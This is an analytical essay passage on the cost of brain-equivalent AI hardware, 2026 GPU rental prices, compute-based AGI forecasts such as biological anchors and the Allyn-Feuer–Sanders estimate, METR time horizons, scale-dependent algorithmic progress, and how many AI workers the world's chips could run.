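The $2.74 comes from an index of completed rentals at neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. The median advertised price was higher, at $3.53 across 36 listings. Using that median would raise every 2026 price in the table by 29%, which is small compared with the differences of tenfold or more between rows.

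### What the prices leave out

The $26,000 in the formula covers only the chip, whereas rent also covers the server around it, the electricity and the building. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in their sceptical forecast *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, list a complete server with eight H100s at $349,000, or about $43,600 per chip. Over three years of constant use, that comes to $1.66 an hour. They estimate that electricity, including cooling, adds 10 cents. The remaining dollar or so of the rent has to cover the building, staff, borrowing, idle hours and profit. Using $43,600 in the formula instead of $26,000 delays each date by about 1.3 years.

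The speeds are also peak speeds from the manufacturer's specifications. Real programs run below peak speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data. If a program keeps the arithmetic circuits busy 40% of the time, it needs 2.5 times as many chips to reach the same speed, and the hardware for a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s costs $6.85 an hour.

Using less precise numbers could make the hardware cheaper. The H100's speed is usually given for 16-bit numbers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a best case of 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which assumes that the chip uses shorter numbers and skips many of the zeros. Nobody knows how precise the arithmetic in a brain-equivalent program would have to be. Neurons' spikes are noisy, which suggests that 16 bits may be more than enough.

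Memory could change the cost estimate most. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is fast and sits next to the processor. Holding 10¹⁴ bytes of synapse strengths in it takes 1,250 H100s, which rent for about $3,400 an hour. Holding 10¹⁵ bytes costs about $34,000 an hour. If each AI mind needs that much fast memory, human-level hardware isn't affordable yet, even if 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is plenty.

### The TEPS forecast

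The 2015 forecast predicted that hardware matching the brain's communication would cost under $100 an hour by 2029 at the latest. Graph 500 ranks machines by their speed on the TEPS benchmark but lists no prices, so its results alone can't test the forecast. A rough price estimate is possible for one machine, the cluster of 8,192 H100s on which NVIDIA reached 410 trillion TEPS. At $2.74 an hour each, the chips rent for about $22,400 an hour, or $55 an hour per trillion TEPS. At that rate, matching the brain's 18 trillion to 640 trillion TEPS would cost between $990 and $35,000 an hour.

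That is not quite a fair test of the forecast, since AI Impacts used the cost of owning a machine for five years, plus energy. On that basis, an H100 in its server costs about $1.10 an hour, and matching the brain's communication costs between $390 and $14,000 an hour. The price per TEPS has fallen between fivefold and twelvefold since 2015, whereas the assumed tenfold fall every four years would have cut it more than 500-fold.

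For the forecast to come true even for the lowest brain estimate, the price has to fall by another factor of four to ten by 2029. Three years of 49% annual improvement in TEPS per dollar would lower it by a factor of 3.3. NVIDIA's cluster was probably not the cheapest way to buy TEPS, so a machine designed for value might already provide them at a lower price. Still, the forecast looks likely to miss, and for the higher brain estimates it will miss by a lot.

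### Can 49% a year continue?

Epoch AI measures price-performance by dividing the total peak performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by their total cost. The series covers 24 kinds of chip from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. Epoch weights each operation by the number of bits in the numbers it uses, so one 16-bit operation counts as two 8-bit operations.

Price-performance grew unevenly, rising by only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the GB300. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the average growth rate is 36% to 66% a year. Over ten years, those rates would multiply performance per dollar by 22 and 159, so $100 an hour in 2036 would buy between 8 × 10¹⁷ and 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. This range is too narrow, because the interval reflects only the scatter in three years of data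 and doesn't allow for a change in the trend.

A longer comparison gives some support to the 49% rate. The GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016, which also works out to 49% a year over nine years. At AI Impacts' slower rate of tenfold every ten to sixteen years, however, performance per dollar grows only fourfold to tenfold in a decade. Hardware that matches the brain would then still become affordable by 2036 if the brain runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but not if it runs at 10¹⁸.

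Prices could also fall without any better technology. The TPU v6e, an AI chip that Google designs for itself, supplies 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100. Much of the gap exists because Epoch AI counts only what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU, while the price of an H100 includes Nvidia's profit. Outside customers can't get Google's price, but the comparison suggests that strong competition could make chips much cheaper.

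Electricity limits how far the price can fall at the high end. At 10 cents an hour each, the thousand H100s needed for 10¹⁸ FLOP/s use $100 of electricity an hour, about twice the total price in the 2036 column. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found that FLOP/s per watt rose 1.8-fold between Nvidia's A100 and H100 servers, which were about three years apart. If that pace held for ten years, the electricity would cost about $14 an hour. The projected total of $51 would then be possible, but electricity would make up more than a quarter of it.

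### Why rents rose in 2026

The table assumes that rents fall with the price of computing power, but in 2026 they rose. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. That increase cancels about ten months of progress at 49% a year. Carmen Li of the price-index firm Silicon Data says in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that rents fell for all chips in 2025, then rose by 15 to 20% from January 2026.

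CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese market report from early December, cites an index showing that the rent of Nvidia's newer B200 chip also rose, from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour in three months. A B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic but rented for more than three times as much, so its renters paid more for each FLOP. They also got more memory and faster connections, which matter a lot for running large AI models.

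Rents and price-performance can rise at the same time because they depend on different things. Rents depend on how many chips are available and how much people want them, and it takes many months to make and install more. SemiAnalysis argues that renters could absorb a large increase because AI tools were returning five to ten times what they cost to use. Price-performance depends mostly on which chips people are buying, so it improves when buyers switch to a better chip, even if every existing chip is in use.

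The difference between a chip's cost and its rent goes to the owner. CFi.CN reports that at late-2026 rents, cloud companies earn back what they spent on chips in about nine months. At that rate, a chip that lasts three years or more is very profitable. High profits attract more supply, and over a decade competition should pull rents back towards costs. The ten-year projection therefore uses the trend in purchase prices, although that trend would have been wrong for 2026.

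There is also less evidence on 2026 purchase prices than there seems to be. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, still gives 49% a year, but its sales data stop at the end of 2025. The data also cover the prices of chips rather than whole servers, and server prices jumped in 2026.

Rising memory prices caused the jump. SemiAnalysis estimated that in the first quarter of 2026 contract prices for two common types of memory were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised prices by more than the extra cost of the parts. Some cloud companies decided that new servers would no longer earn enough, and delayed or cancelled their orders. With fewer new machines coming, customers competed harder for the old ones. Owners of H100s installed in 2023 had bought their memory before the increase, so they could charge more rent without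 having paid more for the hardware.

Scarce memory therefore raises the price of human-level hardware even if arithmetic keeps getting cheaper. The effect is largest if AI needs close to as much storage as the brain has, because a machine with that much storage needs most of its chips for their memory.

In late November there were signs that the shortage was easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, writes that SpaceX cut the rent it charges for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11, as Anthropic handed back chips and restrictions on Chinese customers freed up others. Brokers told The Information that some start-ups were quietly looking for someone to take over their servers (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*).

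The price indexes show a smaller change. In the week to 28 November, the rental price of the B300, one of the newest chips, fell 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The B200 rose to $9.52, and the H100 and the similar H200 also gained. SpaceX's new price is close to the B300's market rate, so the company may have been charging too much before. CFi.CN describes a small, one-off dip followed by stable prices. A few weeks of mixed reports aren't enough to show that the trend in rents has reversed.

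Prices were already falling for people who use AI rather than rent chips. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### A sceptical forecast

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders reached a far more pessimistic conclusion from similar chip prices. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in transistor physics. They asked whether AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work by 2043 at a human cost of $25 an hour or less. They estimated a 16% chance that running costs would fall that low, assuming that researchers had already found the necessary algorithms and a fast way to train them. After including all their other conditions, they estimated a 0.4% chance of such AI by 2043.

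By one estimate, the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). The estimate starts from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, then multiplies by about a thousand because real neurons are more complicated than artificial ones, and by another hundred because a neuron is always computing whether to fire. With H100 GPUs at $2.50 an hour, matching that computation would cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour. Reducing this to $25 an hour would take an improvement of about five orders of magnitude.

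They expected hardware to supply at most two of the five. Between the A100 and the H100, performance per dollar had grown by about 27% a year. Fifteen years at that rate would multiply it by nearly forty, and they left five more years for building enough chips. The rest would have to come from AI that needs much less computing than a brain. They considered this an open question, so they divided the possible computing requirements into ten equally likely steps, from 10¹⁶ FLOP/s or less up to 10²⁵ or more. Combining these with their odds for hardware gives the 16%. About 10 of the 16 points come from the lowest step.

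Their guess of $2.50 an hour to rent an H100 in a large order is close to the price in October 2026, though the cheapest they could find in 2023 was $4.76. Their growth rate looks too low so far. They saw progress slowing from one Nvidia generation to the next, but the GB300 offers 2.9 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 did in 2023. If the 49% annual rate held for their fifteen years, hardware would improve about 400-fold, rather than the 40-fold their rate implies.

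The brain estimate is harder to judge because no later measurement has settled it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders present it as the top of Carlsmith's range, which they give as 10¹⁵ to 10²¹, but it is at least a thousand times the top of Carlsmith's main estimate. They also thought it "astonishing" that one chip could match a brain, but their surprise isn't evidence. Their extra factor of a hundred is doubtful too, since Carlsmith's count already includes the computation that decides whether a neuron fires.

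Changing these two inputs in their calculation shows how much each one matters. In the third row of the table, all ten steps are five orders of magnitude lower and centre on 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

| Inputs | Chance of running costs below $25 an hour |
|---|---|
| As Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had them | 16% |
| Hardware improves 400-fold | 30% |
| Computing needs centre on 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 66% |
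| Both changes | 80% |

The estimate about doubles if chips improve faster and quadruples if the brain does less computation than assumed. At October 2026 rental prices, $25 an hour buys 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If the low estimates of the brain's computation are right, hardware is already cheap enough and the remaining obstacles are in the software.

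## Does human-level AI follow once the hardware is cheap?

By Carlsmith's best guess, hardware equal to a brain has cost less than $100 an hour since about 2015. According to the second step of the hardware argument, people will develop human-level AI within two or three decades of that date, which means by 2035 to 2045. As of 2026, AI systems can prove famous theorems and finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day, but they do much worse at work that calls for judgement. Cheap hardware clearly helped, but developers used it for enormous training runs, and the results of each run depended on algorithms that nobody had in 2015.

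### Easy ideas or deep secrets

Grace's two extremes lead to different predictions about those eleven years. Human-level AI should have followed cheap hardware almost at once if the brain uses easy algorithmic ideas, but the hardware should have changed little if the brain holds large algorithmic secrets. Grace already had some evidence against the first extreme in 2015. Moravec's figure for the brain converts to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which cost about $3 an hour at the time. If Moravec was right, and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have started.

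Between the extremes, hardware can help in two ways. It can make up for inefficient software. *On AI and Compute*, an essay from 2019, reduces this to a formula:

capability = compute × algorithms

Hardware can also help researchers improve the software. Most ideas in machine learning fail, and researchers usually find out whether one works by trying it, so a faster computer lets them test more ideas. Better algorithms may therefore follow cheap hardware after a delay.

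The formula can also be read pessimistically. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computing used in the biggest AI projects had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012. Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took this as a reason for pessimism, because everyone had already seen what the systems could do. If they had used far more computing than people thought, their algorithms had to be worse than people thought. The essay argued in response that nobody could measure capability well enough to be sure. It ranked AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, about level with a blackbird by the size of its "brain". A commenter rated the blackbird higher because it copes with the open world and has only one lifetime to learn, while AlphaZero played millions of games.

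Several well-known critics thought human-level AI was held back mainly by a lack of good enough algorithms. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, in *One Half of a Manifesto* (2000), observed that software tends to become slower and more bloated as computers get faster, which uses up the gain. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had spent decades on programs that make analogies, because he considered analogy the core of thought. He expected human-level AI to need a much deeper understanding of concepts than anyone had. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) that software was the biggest bottleneck and that nobody was close to the right algorithms. He therefore gave little weight to hardware trends, though he still thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100.

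Lanier's objection is strongest for programs that people write line by line. The code that trains a modern AI model is fairly short, and a bigger computer can train a bigger model without adding much code that could contain errors. Hofstadter's objection has held up less well, because language models learned to make analogies without anyone supplying the theory of concepts he was waiting for. He said in a 2023 interview that their progress had shaken some of his core beliefs. Chalmers was right that an important algorithm was missing in 2010. Google researchers did not publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models, until 2017. But the transformer's advantage over older designs is greatest on very large computers, so hardware trends deserved more weight than he gave them.

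### The cost of a lifetime of learning

Because training an AI takes far more computing than running it, the price of an hour of brain-equivalent hardware is a poor guide to when human-level AI becomes possible. A better one is the price of all the computing that a brain does while it learns. A person becomes a capable adult in about a billion seconds, or 32 years. At Carlsmith's best guess, that comes to:

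10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so one chip would need 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 694,000 hours, to do 10²⁴ FLOP. At $2.74 an hour, that would cost $1.9 million. A thousand chips would finish in a month. Across Carlsmith's full range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the cost would run from $19,000 to $190 million.

These figures are probably too low for a real project. Evolution has already shaped a baby's brain to learn certain things quickly, and AI systems tend to need more practice than people do. Ryan Carey calculated that a person would take about 300 years to play as many games of Go as AlphaGo Zero did in training. Running a computer at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for that long would cost about $18 million. Developers also rarely succeed at the first attempt. A thousand failed training runs, each one lifetime long, would cost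 $1.9 billion, which the largest AI companies could afford.

Early results count against the lifetime estimate. OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, a third of a lifetime, and Google's PaLM used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2022, two and a half lifetimes. PaLM could explain jokes and write simple programs, but it fell far short of an adult's range of abilities. If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, then models trained with the methods of 2022 learned much less from a lifetime's computing than a person does.

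*On AI and Compute* used a higher figure for the brain, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and predicted that by 2024 some project would use as much computing as a brain does in 18 years (about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP). GPT-4's training used that much in 2022. The largest runs of 2025, at around 10²⁶ FLOP, used about 300 years' worth. The essay predicted that AI developers would be "left waiting on algorithmic advances" after the 18-year mark. Developers did need those advances, but they kept buying more hardware while they worked on them.

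### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, turned this kind of reasoning into a full forecast. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020. "Transformative" meant having an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra didn't know which biological comparison was right, so she used several and gave each a probability:

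| Anchor | What it counts | Rough size in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to adulthood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network (three versions) | Training a network that runs on about as much computing as a brain | 10³⁰ and up | 65% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | The computing in all nervous systems since they first evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

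She kept the last 10% for the possibility that none of the anchors was high enough.

The neural network anchors combine biology with measurements of existing AI. Cotra allowed the network about ten times the brain's computing, in case engineers design less efficiently than evolution. She then used trends at the time to estimate how many training examples a network of that size needs. An example can be short, such as guessing the next word, or long, such as a project that takes months to succeed or fail. If each example lasts a thousand times as long, training takes a thousand times the computing. The three versions assume short, medium and long examples, which is why their estimates span so many powers of ten.

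The evolution anchor is a kind of ceiling. It assumes about 10²¹ small animals alive at any moment, each with a nervous system that does about 10⁴ FLOP/s, for a billion years (3 × 10¹⁶ seconds):

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 3 × 10¹⁶ ≈ 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP

Evolution produced human intelligence by blind trial and error, so a developer with enough computing could in principle do the same without understanding how minds work. But at October 2026 prices for rented computing, even 10⁴¹ FLOP would cost more than a billion times the world's annual economic output.

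Cotra projected how fast chips would get cheaper, how much companies would spend, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. These projections gave a median date of 2050, which she moved to 2040 in a 2022 update.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He pointed out that a brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and AI programs use power so differently that the comparison is worthless. He thought the same was true of computation, because the amount AI needs depends on what researchers know, and one discovery can reduce it enormously. He also noted that Cotra's median was thirty years away, matching an old joke that AI forecasts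 are always for thirty years away.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were more useful for setting bounds than for picking a year. Yudkowsky gives reasons why AI might need less computing than the anchors imply, and so arrive sooner, but no reason to expect it long after the higher anchors become affordable. On this reading, the forecast only described how much computing would be enough without a discovery that cuts the requirement, so such a discovery wouldn't refute it.

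The comparison with power is flawed because extra training computing usually makes a program better, while extra watts don't. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers can forecast a model's strength from its pre-training loss. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts, and falls fairly smoothly as computing increases. That is a good reason to forecast AI from computing, but it doesn't support the link with biology.

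Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years, a reduction of about fivefold in six years. The best-known later estimate is a halving every eight months, or about 500-fold in six years.

With that correction the anchors look better than Yudkowsky suggested. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020, each of the largest runs of 2025 was worth:

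10²⁶ × 3⁵ ≈ 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP with the methods of 2020

Another year of growth in both brings the figure to about 4 × 10²⁹, near the bottom of the neural network range. AI began to do a skilled person's day of work at about that point, so the long-example and evolution anchors now look far too high. The lifetime anchor looks too low, at least for the methods developers used.

### A mind on a gaming card

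Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies how brain-like AI might work, combines parts of both of Grace's extremes. He thinks the brain has a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has found yet and that would need very little hardware. In 2023 he argued that one gaming graphics card could probably run a human-level AI at human speed. The best such card then cost $1,600, or six cents an hour over three years of constant use, which is close to the price Moravec was waiting for.

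The hard part is fitting a mind into the card's 24 gigabytes of memory, because the brain's synapses seem to store 100 terabytes. Byrnes thinks that counting synapses overstates the brain's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Synapses calculate as well as store information, so if a thousand different calculations use the same fact, the brain may need a thousand synapses to hold it, while a chip can store it once and read it each time. Synapses may also work in groups of about ten, and neurons in columns of about a hundred, in which case a programmer could replace each group or column with a single unit. Byrnes also asks people who believe the larger figure what all that information is, since nobody seems to know thousands of gigabytes' worth of things.

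His discount reduces 100 terabytes to between 100 gigabytes and 1 terabyte. That would fit on 2 to 13 H100s, which cost $5 to $36 an hour. It is still at least four times what the gaming card can hold, so he also has to assume that a good program stores its knowledge more compactly than the brain does.

One objection is that Byrnes assumes part of what he needs to show. He supports the low figure by comparing some of the brain's knowledge with what a 2022 language model stored, but those models were far less capable than people, perhaps partly because they had too little capacity. Developers have since moved to larger models. Kimi K2, an open-weight model released in 2025 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters, which take up 2 terabytes at 16-bit precision. But such models also hold far more facts than any person knows.

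Spare capacity may also help a brain learn from few examples, which people still do much better than AI. Engineers can often compress a network after training, but that doesn't show that the small version could have done the learning. Byrnes suspects that a program could learn directly in the compressed form, but nobody can test this without the algorithm.

There is a decent case that a human-level mind could run on a few chips. The case that 24 gigabytes would be enough is weaker, and neither case helps much in predicting when human-level AI will arrive. If Byrnes is right, hardware stopped being the obstacle long ago, and one discovery could suddenly lead to human-level AI of this kind, whether next year or in forty years.

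### What developers did with the hardware

Developers didn't wait for a compact algorithm. According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. Cheaper chips account for a fairly small part of this. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, while the performance that a dollar buys has improved by a factor of 1.49:

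3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

On a logarithmic scale, bigger budgets supplied about three quarters of the growth in computing and lower prices about a quarter. Carey had expected the 3.5-month doublings to become too expensive within about two and a half years, even for companies as rich as Google. Growth did slow, but only to a doubling every 5.2 months. Moravec and Grace asked when a brain's worth of computing would cost less than a worker, but in practice it mattered more how many thousands of brains' worth a company would pay for at once.

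Developers also found new ways to use computing power. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Developers used this method to make reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with about the same pre-training loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and the reasoning model o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. On Epoch AI's index, which the scores appear to come from, the best models without reasoning improved by about 6 points a year, so the 22-point gap equals more than three years of progress at that rate. Since the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year. However, a model that thinks for longer costs more to run.

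The organisation METR tests how far these abilities go by measuring time horizons, a method explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes them. It then gives the tasks to an AI model and fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) found a horizon of about 50 minutes for the best models of early 2025, and that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

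Progress has been faster since then. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The rise from 50 minutes to 27 hours is five doublings in about twenty months, though the comparison is loose because the tasks changed.

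Even people who follow the subject closely were too cautious. In January 2026 Cotra, who had moved to METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The next leading model came out within weeks and reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The 95% confidence interval for that model was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained few tasks long enough to challenge it.

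METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a systematic error in those task times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

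The systems of late 2026 can also prove major theorems, but they are not yet human-level AI as defined at the start, because they don't match people across the range of mental work. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours, not someone who already knows the project. A model with a two-hour horizon may also fail some two-hour tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

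AI models do worst where success is hard to score. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all mostly about programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which suits reinforcement learning.

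Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the headline figures badly overstate what AI does in real jobs. Naam compared them with data from inside OpenAI and Google on research tasks that staff hand to AI. A projection from benchmark scores implied that the best models of September 2026 could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability, while the companies' data implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The gap is probably smaller, because the projection goes well beyond anything METR measured. METR's 27 hours is for 50% reliability, and a horizon at 80% is always shorter. But even if Naam overstates the gap by a factor of ten, tasks in real workplaces are more than ten times harder for AI than test tasks of the same length.

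Models are much better at proving theorems than at judging arguments, even though the same chips train them to do both. This suggests that progress depends on more than hardware. More computing power might close the gap, but developers first need a method for telling a model when it has judged an argument well.

### How far better algorithms depend on bigger computers

The formula in *On AI and Compute* treats compute and algorithms as separate factors, as do most estimates of algorithmic progress. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of models and concluded that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, or 2.83 times a year. This is the usual source for the claim that pre-training efficiency improves about threefold a year. If the factors are separate, a small laboratory with an old computer gets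 the same 22,000-fold benefit as Google.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this and found the small laboratory gets much less. They took a small modern transformer, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements saved less than half the computing. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers, made a small model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design before 2017. Adding published estimates for better data and other improvements brought the total to about 76 times.

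The rest of the gain seems to appear only at scale. Suppose that an old design's loss falls with training computing *C* as *C*⁻ᵃ, and a new design's falls as *C*⁻ᵇ, where *b* is larger. The two reach the same loss when the new design uses less computing by a factor of

*f*(*C*) ∝ *C*^(1 − *a*/*b*)

If the exponent 1 − *a*/*b* were 0.2, for example, the new design's advantage would grow fourfold every time computing grew a thousandfold. Gundlach and colleagues found a difference of this kind between LSTMs and transformers. The transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one. Extended to the large training runs of 2023, their curves imply a 352-fold advantage. Better rules for balancing the size of a model against the amount of data add a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6:

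352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

This makes up most of the 22,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale, and amounts to about 2.1-fold a year. Two changes, both of which help more on bigger computers, account for 88% of it. For someone training with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same decade of research may have brought just a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in ten years.

So there is no single rate of algorithmic progress. If a series of transformers shares the same modern design and each is trained with more computing power than the last, their efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to an ordinary transformer.

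The extrapolation is the weak point. The largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figure depends on extending the curves about as far as anyone has tried. A little more tuning of the LSTMs could change that figure a lot. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had also looked for changes in the exponents in their own data and found only negligible ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the finding of Gundlach and colleagues conclusive, which seems too strong. But controlled experiments are better evidence than a statistical fit to published results, and the direction of the effect is probably right.

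The same paper offers a different explanation for why the big gains needed scale. Developers knew their computers were about to get much larger, so they looked for algorithms that would work well at that size. If computing had stopped growing, they might have looked for other kinds of improvement and found some.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) partly supports this. Patel and Han trained models with every combination of the public recipes and datasets of 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They think model research still mattered, mainly because it let developers train on huge numbers of chips without the run failing. Improving the data doesn't obviously require a bigger computer, though they suspect that better data helps small models most.

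How much this matters for the future is less clear. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that the usual estimates are too high for a world where computing power stops growing, but thinks the correction is small. AI companies probably compare each model with one from a few months or a year earlier, when computing power wasn't much lower. In Davidson's hypothetical example, removing the effect of the extra computing power reduces a year's gain from about 3-fold to 2.5-fold. The 352-fold figure is so large because it compares designs across a far greater change in scale.

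OpenAI's latest models show how hard it is to separate the effects of hardware and software. In November 2026 the company published the pre-training loss of 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. gw (2026), in the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had the chips to scale up pre-training but failed to do so for two years, and that solving the problem let it apply two years of research and its spare computing power together. If this is correct, software kept OpenAI from making full use of its hardware until 2026, and the spare hardware then made the software improvements look much larger.

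The second step of the hardware argument is therefore on schedule if the brain does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but cheap hardware was only one of the causes. If the brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, AI has come most of the way to human level without affordable human-level hardware, which would mean that software can partly make up for a shortage of hardware. In both cases, much of the progress came from larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues warn that algorithms will also improve more slowly if shortages of energy or chips, or new regulations, stop training runs from growing.

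## How many AI workers could the world's chips run?

The chips that train an AI model can also run copies of it. Once AI can do some kind of work, the number of AI workers depends on how many chips exist and how much of a chip each worker takes up. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) counts 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025, and puts them at roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI uses to compare chips, so the world total was:

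3.4 million × 2.5 ÷ 0.4 ≈ 21 million H100-equivalents

The world's stock of AI chips is probably now above 50 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, so buyers added about 13 million that year. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which implies another 33 million in 2026. The totals cover only chips from the largest designers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips that buyers have received but not yet installed, as well as old chips that have gone out of use.

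### Counting in brains

The simplest way to estimate how many AI workers the world's chips could run is to divide the chips' total computing speed by that of a human brain. The last column of the table also adjusts for working hours, since a chip can run 168 hours a week and a full-time worker works about 40.

| Computing per brain | Brains, end of 2025 | Brains, end of 2026 | Full-time workers with the same weekly hours, end of 2026 |
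|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 2 billion | 5 billion | 21 billion |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 20 million | 50 million | 210 million |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 200,000 | 500,000 | 2.1 million |

The world has roughly 3.5 billion human workers. If matching the human brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is Carlsmith's best guess, the world's AI chips could add about 6% to the total hours people work. If it takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the chips would add about as many workers as the largest employer has.

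The hundredfold difference between those two estimates matters less than it seems because the stock of chips is growing so fast. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world's chips will be able to supply more hours of work than the human workforce around 2030 if each AI worker needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and around 2035 if each needs 10¹⁷.

### Counting in tokens

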